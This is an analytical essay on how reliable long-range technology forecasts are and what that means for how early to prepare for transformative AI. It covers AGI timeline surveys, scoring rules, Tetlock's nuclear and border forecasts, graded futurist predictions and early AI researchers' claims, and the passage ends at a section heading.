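# Forecasting track records and how early to prepare for transformative technology

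## What is being forecast, and what decision depends on it?

Technology forecasters estimate when a new technology will arrive, how well it will work and how it will affect society. Most forecasts concern modest things, such as next year's battery prices. A small share concern transformative technology, meaning technology whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Artificial intelligence (AI) is currently the main candidate. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expect human-level systems within one to four years.

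Governments that accept such a date would have to write emergency plans, and companies would have to secure their systems. Some people also want development slowed or halted until safety work catches up. These measures cost money, and much of it would be wasted if the technology were forty years off, so it matters a good deal how reliable the dates are. The usual reason to doubt them is that experts have predicted human-level machines before, and the machines did not arrive.

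### Several targets, several dates

Nobody can forecast when a transformative technology will arrive without first defining it. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use, some of them very different from each other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest term. Sarma and colleagues prefer to define it as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, which leaves open which work counts and how much is "most". Surveys of AI researchers usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the RAND report defines inconsistently. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, which the human authors then checked and revised.) Its summary defines HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task, while a later chapter defines it as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A machine could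 meet the second standard long before the first.

An automated coder is much narrower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. One would expect an automated coder to arrive early, because it might be unable to teach a class or run a warehouse. One would expect transformative AI to arrive last, because it is defined by changes in the economy and society, and a system that never left the laboratory might cause none.

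The choice of target can move a forecast date by most of a century. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues give two explanations for this 69-year gap that do not fit together very well. In one place they say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability; in another they attribute the gap to the wording of the questions. If wording explains even part of it, many of the researchers had no settled opinion on the timing. Both dates had also moved earlier since a survey the previous year, when the medians were 2060 and 2164.

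Even under a single definition, a forecast can refer to three different events. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people build it into products and daily work. Later still, it affects productivity, employment or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. American manufacturers began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so past gaps between these events may be a poor guide.

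### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, and is best given as a probability for each date. For example, in *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

His median is therefore 2034, but he gives a 25% chance to 2027 or sooner and another 25% to after 2045 or never, so it would be a mistake to report that he "predicts AGI in 2034". If 2034 passes without AGI, that won't show his forecast was wrong, because he gave that outcome a 50% chance. He also forecasts AI's use separately from its ability, giving a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them.

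Many timelines are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which he thought too confident. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. If governments slowed development and the automated coder arrived in 2040, nobody could fairly count that against him.

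### How to score a forecast

One test of such numbers is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

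A forecaster also gets a better Brier score by giving higher probabilities on days when the event happens than on days when it does not. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a bill will pass, a 60% chance that a product will launch by June and a 20% chance that a minister will resign. The bill passes, the product is late and the minister stays.

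- Bill: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Product: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- Minister: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The sum is 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Someone who was certain of the bill, the launch and the minister staying would have scored 0.33 despite getting two of the three right, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

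If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, Alexander's 25% forecast for that date will have a squared gap of about 0.06, while a 60% forecast would have one of 0.36. That is a real difference, but we can learn little about either forecaster from one question. A track record, meaning the scored results of a person's, group's or method's past forecasts, has to cover more than that. No one has a track record on the arrival of AGI, because it has not happened. People can score nearer predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measured progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

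With no record of the event itself, people estimate its chances from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. If forty past announcements each promised a machine within ten years, and six of the machines came on time, the base rate is 15%. The hard part is choosing the class. Today's AI forecasts could be grouped with earlier forecasts of thinking machines, with extrapolations of measured trends in any field, or with scientists' warnings about dangers they study, and there is no reason to expect these classes to have the same base rate.

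### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

Some of the best-known AI timelines moved sharply in November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives METR's estimate of the speed-up as the biggest reason for their new forecasts. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028 at 35–65%.

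These are large changes for professional AI forecasters. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even so, the most aggressive version of the group's model, run on his estimates, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI as large as the one they now infer from METR's figures. The group had changed its forecasts before. Its researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved back towards earlier dates in 2026, according to *a visualization of changing agi timelines*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a reader who acted on each of these dates would have changed plans several times in two years.

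The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind the November change. Zvi takes short timelines seriously, but in a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam is much more sceptical, and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than the influential forecasts project, and that the gap is growing. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures. METR studied Anthropic, so his findings and METR's may conflict less than they seem to.

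*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when more than half the institute's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. The experts' median date, if it happens at all, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the unconditional chance of agreed AGI is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median falls later, somewhere in the 2050s. Superforecasters, people selected for high measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments (mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so), also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

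Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, falls in between. In 2020 its median forecast for AGI was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. A public question needs conditions that someone can verify, which narrows what is being forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the Metaculus definition for including robotics, which could make it harder to meet than a definition based on remote office work, and for not requiring long-running independent work or new scientific insight. The forecasters also seem unusually keen on AI.

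| Forecast | When made | Target | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only this than only the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, with no deliberate slowdown |
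| Metaculus, as given by Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria, robotics included | Median about 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

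Definitions explain only part of this spread, and the forecasters also disagree about what will happen. Top-expert-dominating AI is, if anything, a higher standard of skill than the one the expert panel considered, yet Lifland and colleagues give it 35–65% before 2028, while the panel's figures come to 20% by 2039. The panel's target adds a limit on cost and a vote among panelists, either of which could delay the date, and the panel answered half a year before the METR estimate. Still, it would be surprising if these differences accounted for the whole gap.

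### What to do about it

Someone who has to act on such a spread can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning about, or precaution against, a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. A dike that held back a flood was therefore not a false alarm, even though the town stayed dry. A miss is a real harm that nobody prepared for in time.

How early a preparation must start depends on its lead time, the time it takes to become ready. A safeguard with a seven-year lead time, begun in 2027, is ready in 2034, and on Alexander's timeline there is an even chance that AGI arrives before then. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how long they thought they had. Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious or irreversible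 harm does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against it.

Three arguments recur in this dispute. Sceptics argue that past forecasts failed, so we should discount this one. They say people predicted human-level machines by dates that have since passed, and the new dates come from the same sort of people with the same sort of confidence. The strength of this base-rate argument depends on how bad the record is and whether today's forecasts belong in the same class as the old ones. The size of the discount also matters, because a planner would still have plenty to do if the chance for 2027 fell from 50% to 20%, but not if it fell to nearly zero. Alexander already makes some allowance for this argument, since part of the probability he leaves for dates after 2045 is a concession to the "outside view", the habit of judging a case by its reference class.

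People who take warnings about AI seriously often respond by comparing them to warnings about climate change. They point out that the planet warmed as climate scientists had warned, though many people doubted them, and conclude that we should heed the AI researchers who face the same doubt now. This argument also appeals to a reference class, but one more favorable to AI forecasters. It works only if the climate forecasts were accurate and AI forecasters share whatever made them so. The doubt isn't evidence either way, since people also doubt forecasters who turn out to be wrong.

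The remaining argument is that preparation demands so little compared with the harm it could prevent that the exact date matters little. Sarma and colleagues come close to this view when they urge governments to prepare for a range of AI futures, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability. The argument is quite persuasive for an emergency plan or a better monitoring system. But Lifland and colleagues would ideally have an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. The argument is weaker here because a pause, whatever its merits, demands much more, and they rest its urgency on the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027. Zvi would have planners cover both cases. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if the technology arrives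 later.

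## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

The sceptics' base-rate argument assumes that long-range forecasts usually fail, which is hard to check. Writers usually support their view of long-range forecasting with a few old forecasts, choosing ones that now look prescient if they think it works and flops if they think it hopeless. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for large collections of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and that someone had later scored. He found a few, but decided that he could learn very little from them.

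### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to be judged right or wrong. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate these had to be to count as reliable. Forecasters that year also expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might qualify, and so might a program that can only pass IQ tests. It is much easier to check a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

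Even a precise forecast is hard to score if nobody collected the right data. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely gave their degree of confidence, so we can't check their calibration. Usually there was also no baseline from a simple method or an ordinary educated person answering the same questions at the same time, so we can't distinguish a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, since nobody seems to have planned to check their answers.

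The scored forecasts may also differ from the ones we care about. Muehlhauser wanted to know how far to trust Open Philanthropy's own forecasts, some of which concern events that have never happened before. A good record of forecasting population growth is weak evidence that forecasts of such events, or of a technology without precedent, will be accurate.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of long-range forecasts, Mullins (2018). Muehlhauser knew beforehand that it would share several of these problems, because it followed the design of an earlier study, but he hoped to learn something from it anyway. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first occur in about a given year. This let him count a forecast as approximately correct, but many forecasts don't fit that form. For example, one forecast from 1983 was that large corporate farms with absentee owners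 would *not* make up a significant number of farms before 2000, which doesn't clearly predict the first occurrence of anything. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. He thought that the other collections he had found, including one by Kott and Perconti (2018), had many of the same limitations.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

One later study avoids most of these problems, though it has others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent years scoring experts' predictions about world politics, mostly on questions that resolved within five years. He once wrote that the accuracy of their predictions "declined toward chance five years out". But he had also asked small groups some questions with much longer horizons, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock,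 Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate those forecasts were.

In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Nearly all the candidates were countries, but one entry covered terrorist and other non-state groups. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list, and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries that obviously would not build a bomb, such as Iceland. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including the one on Russia and Ukraine.

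The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The last two columns are baselines. One always predicts no change, and the other always predicts the true frequency of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | "No change" every time | True base rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
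| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

All of these scores look impressive next to the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time, but mostly because big changes were rare, so a rule that never expects any does well. The baselines in the last two columns are a better comparison, and on nuclear weapons the specialists beat both comfortably at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years they gave an average chance of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, so their results were not just alarmism that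 happened to be right about three countries.

Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. They gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average chance of only 37%, slightly less than the non-specialists did. Both groups still beat the baselines, but their lead over the base rate had shrunk to 0.02 by 25 years. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, and error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for the other subject.

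Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because nuclear engineers know what it takes to build a bomb, while political scientists have no comparable knowledge of how states break up. This is plausible. For example, one of the 1997 forecasters wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea, which ended up taking nine years, was five to ten years away.

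But the study is very small, as its designers acknowledge. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, based on how they described their own careers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a chance was below 5% had to write zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

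The results also depend on fewer events than the statistics suggest. The main comparison between specialists and others covers 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and horizon. The event happened in ten of these, but all ten come from three countries, and five depend on Pakistan's decision to conduct tests in 1998. The study therefore shows that some people could forecast something 25 years ahead, which some sceptics had called impossible, but not how often such forecasts are possible.

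### Good scores and rare disasters

In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5%, and the others gave 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

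We see only one run of history, so we can't tell from the scores whether the true risk was 5% a year and the specialists were lucky, or the risk was tiny and the others were too worried. This matters for anyone deciding whether to prepare for a rare disaster, because a forecaster can build an excellent record by saying "probably not" every year until the disaster happens.

Tetlock and colleagues would therefore use a different score for catastrophes. The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives a disaster a 50% chance scores 0.69 if it happens, while someone who gives it 1% scores 4.6. The Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.98, so the logarithmic score penalizes people considerably more for dismissing a risk that turns out to be real. It still can't penalize them for dismissing a disaster that is narrowly avoided.

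### How risk adds up over time

Long-range forecasters also have to turn a risk over a short period into a risk over a long one. If the chance of an event is the same in every period, and the periods are independent, then the chance that it happens at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^T

where *f* is the chance in one period and T is the number of periods. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 99%. The chance of getting through a hundred such years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 36.6%. That leaves a 63.4% chance of at least one war in the century.

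People often use shortcuts instead. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. The forecasters in Tetlock's study did better. Their 10-year and 25-year answers differed from the formula's by about eight percentage points on average, and were closer to it than to simple addition. But most of those who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

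The coarse scale makes this result a bit hard to interpret. A forecaster who sees a 4% risk over five years should see about 8% over ten years and 18% over 25. The scale forced that person to round these to 0%, 10% and 20%. Those answers are sensible, but the formula starts from the recorded 0% and so gives 0% for every later date.

The formula's constant yearly chance is a reasonable model for accidents but a worse one for inventions, which may become more likely as research advances or less likely when a promising approach fails. The formula is still useful as a check. At a constant rate, a 10% chance that a technology arrives within five years implies a 41% chance within 25 years. Someone who gives 10% for five years but only 12% for 25 needs to explain why the yearly chance would drop so sharply after year five.

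### Scoring the futurists

Tetlock's subjects answered questions about politics. The technology forecasts we have are mostly in books and essays by people described as futurists, and these again have all the problems Muehlhauser identified.

*The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was one of the most respected of these books and included a list of 100 technology predictions. For a 2002 paper, Richard Albright asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to grade the list independently on a five-point scale (Open Philanthropy 2017). They judged about 45% of the predictions accurate.

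We can't say how good Kahn and Wiener's 45% is without knowing how likely a well-read person of the time would have thought their predictions were. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident in their predictions, and on that reading they were grossly overconfident. If they were 90% sure of each one, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Had they said 45% every time, they would have scored just under 0.25, about the same as saying 50%. But saying 50% every time may be the wrong comparison. If a well-read person of the time would have given each prediction a 10% chance, that person would have scored 0.37, and Kahn and Wiener's list would have contained a lot of valuable information.

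Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century, and critics had replied that people are bad at predicting the future. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a good deal about technology and were famous for something other than accurate predictions. Arb ignored their fiction, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions, and graded each for accuracy and difficulty. Karnofsky's summary, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, covers the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

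| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Same, for difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Some of the successes are striking. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also expected phones to have screens for studying documents and photographs. But he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, and Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) calls the writers neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky calls Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad. Overall,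 he thinks their record looks fine, especially for people who put so little effort into forecasting.

The percentages, however, leave out the ambiguous cases, and counting those as failures lowers the share of correct predictions across all three writers from 44% to 37%. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. That may be the best one can do, but it makes the scores weak evidence of whether the writers could get the timing right, which is what a planner needs to know.

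It is also odd that Asimov and Clarke did better on predictions rated difficult than on the rest. The graders knew how things had turned out, and the top level of the difficulty scale was for "prescient" predictions, so they may well have sometimes rated a prediction difficult partly because it had come true. It is also possible that Asimov and Clarke were better at bold predictions.

### Why Luu's scores are so much lower

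Dan Luu, who writes about software and used to work at Google, reached a much harsher verdict. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and tried to score everyone whose predictions he could find. Ray Kurzweil got 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. Luu concluded that every futurist on the list had a poor record.

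The disagreement is partly about whose forecasts to score. Professional futurists attract readers with bold claims about how different the world will be. Asimov and Clarke could make such claims in their novels, and many of Clarke's correct non-fiction predictions were that progress would be fairly unexciting.

Measured accuracy also depends on who grades the predictions. Kurzweil claims to have been right 86% of the time, counting predictions as essentially correct if they were off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind one popular version of that claim and judged 7% of the predictions correct. Karnofsky cites two other reviews of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In the first, about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false. In the second, false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. These reviews don't all cover the same predictions,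 which explains some of the spread but probably not all of it.

*Automating Arb's Big Three Report* offers a small test of how much scores depend on the grader. Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting group Sage, had language models extract and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, using broadly the same rules as Arb. Ten predictions appeared on both the models' list and Arb's, and seven of them received the same score. The models were generally harsher on the other three. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so independent graders may well agree less often. The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single article.

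Finally, Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make non-obvious predictions that come true reasonably often, while Luu asks whether you could have relied on what these forecasters told you. Kurzweil, for example, predicted self-driving cars by 2010, unlimited life expectancy by 2011 and nanotechnology everywhere by 2019. Someone could get a respectable share of individual predictions right even though preparing for the world they described would have been a waste of money.

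Karnofsky seems right that the record does not justify ignoring long-range forecasts. Even one success in three can be useful when success would have surprised most people. But that is not enough reason to trust anyone's predicted date. He also mentions two other studies that found overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, though he had read only their abstracts. As he says, such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. The same is true of nearly every hit rate in this literature, including his own.

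### Judgment against trend lines

An alternative to relying on people's opinions is to extend a trend. This may reduce the influence of forecasters' concern for their reputations, and it gives a number that we can check. Muehlhauser lists simple extrapolation among the baselines that forecasters should have to beat.

In a roughly similar comparison in Tetlock's study, forecasters beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years on both subjects, even though the base rate was calculated from outcomes they could not yet know. But they were forecasting rare events. The cost of a technology often falls a little every year, so a forecaster who ignores the trend discards most of the available information.

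Luu's examples show how people go wrong when they do use trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and would be growing by more than a year every year within ten years. If that continued, people could expect to live indefinitely. According to Luu, the real figures at the time were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. A graph of life expectancy since 1950 would have suggested slow and perhaps slowing growth, so Kurzweil's mistake was to misjudge the trend rather than to trust the data too much.

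Computer chips are a harder case, because the trend really was exponential. Many futurists writing around 2000 assumed that computers would keep getting faster at the same rate. Luu recalls that engineers already expected smaller transistors to soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and that students heard about this in undergraduate classes. A good forecast made in 2000 would have spread its probability over several outcomes, with a lot of weight on a severe slowdown. Making that forecast would have required knowing why chips had been improving.

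A forecaster can also get a cost trend right and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would become cheaper, and he inferred that homes would have many lines. He also thought calls would become so cheap that phone companies would stop tracking them individually. But people make only so many calls, and storing a record of each costs almost nothing.

These are good reasons not to extend a curve without understanding it, but they are weaker evidence against extrapolation as a method. In each case a person used their judgment to choose the trend, the starting point and the story about what would follow. A fair test would fix a rule in advance, apply it to many technologies, and compare the results with expert forecasts of the same costs on the same dates. It would also leave out the story, since a rule that predicts the price of a phone line does not predict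 how many phone lines people will want.

### What accurate forecasters had in common

The best-supported advice is to average several people's forecasts. In Tetlock's study, the average of a large enough group beat its typical member on both subjects and at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 25 years. This makes sense if much of the disagreement at long range is noise, because averaging then partly cancels individual errors, though it won't correct an error that everybody shares.

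Detailed knowledge also seems to help, at least in some fields. Luu contrasts his futurists with the programmer Steve Yegge, whose predictions from 2004 were about 50% accurate, and with Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. They all knew their subject well. Yegge also graded himself more harshly than Luu did, whereas the futurists tended to remember their successes. But Luu chose these predictors from memory, knowing they had been accurate, and he acknowledges that this could bias his comparison. Yegge was also mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. And knowledge is not enough, as the border specialists in Tetlock's study and Steve Ballmer both show. Ballmer had as much information as earlier leaders of Microsoft, but he said there was no chance that the iPhone would get a significant market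 share.

The evidence on short-range forecasting is better. Tetlock and colleagues cite gains in accuracy of 8–12% from training forecasters and 25–40% from selecting superforecasters. But most questions in the tournament that identified the superforecasters had horizons of one to six months. Muehlhauser notes that superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before, so their accuracy may decline slowly as horizons lengthen, but no one knows whether it holds up over 20 years. No long-range experiment has randomly assigned forecasters to different methods, so we don't know whether any of these methods improves long-range accuracy or is only correlated with it.

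Betting against people with rash opinions reliably produces a good record, but it is of little help in deciding how early to prepare for transformative technology. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly this way. Luu admires this but points out that someone who follows this strategy will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. By then it may be too late to start any preparation that takes a long time.

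## Did earlier generations of AI experts predict human-level AI too soon?

A few researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected human-level AI too soon, and people who say that experts have been wrong about AI before are usually thinking of them. But some of their best-known statements were more modest than people remember, and a journalist may have made up the most extreme one. Working for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original wording of many early forecasts. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people who retell the story commonly exaggerate it.

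### What the founders wrote

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted ten men to spend two months working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems, but gave no date for human-level AI. They thought the main obstacle was that people couldn't write good enough programs, rather than a lack of computing power.

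In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, but think they would have seemed the most reliable available at the time. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, so there was little reason to suspect parsing an English sentence would be much harder. "Very wrong" seems a little harsh for a text that promised only one significant advance. But John McCarthy, one of the organisers, said fifty years later that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

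Forecasts with dates soon followed. The table lists the main ones that Muehlhauser found, including two by the mathematician I. J. Good.

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | Machines will handle the full range of problems that human minds have tackled, "in a visible future" | None | Too vague to score |
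| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will have the ability to do every job that people do | 1980 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | None; Minsky died in 2016 | Did not happen, but he only said "may" |
| Good, 1962 | Machines will take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978 | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" this century | 2000 | Did not happen |
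| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | The 1990s, roughly | Wrong |

The chess prediction appears in Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a banquet speech that Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957. Some people doubted it immediately. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who laughed at it because he "knew too much about chess", though he misdates the speech to 1956.

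Simon's 1960 forecast is harder to judge. Muehlhauser doubts that it refers to human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does perfectly well, if the machine is even more useful elsewhere. Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do "technologically" from what people would still do "economically". So he seems to have forecast, wrongly, that machines would be capable of any job by 1980. But he didn't expect them to put everyone out of work, which people who quote him rarely mention.

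Marvin Minsky may not have made the most extreme forecast attributed to the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away, but he vehemently denied having said it. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to explore the moon. Minsky later said he had believed it would take between four and four hundred years. However, Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, and in 1967 Minsky had been "convinced" that a generation would be enough.

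I. J. Good kept revising his date. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, in 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. What he was predicting varied a little, but each date was 16 to 24 years away when he gave it.

### How many researchers agreed

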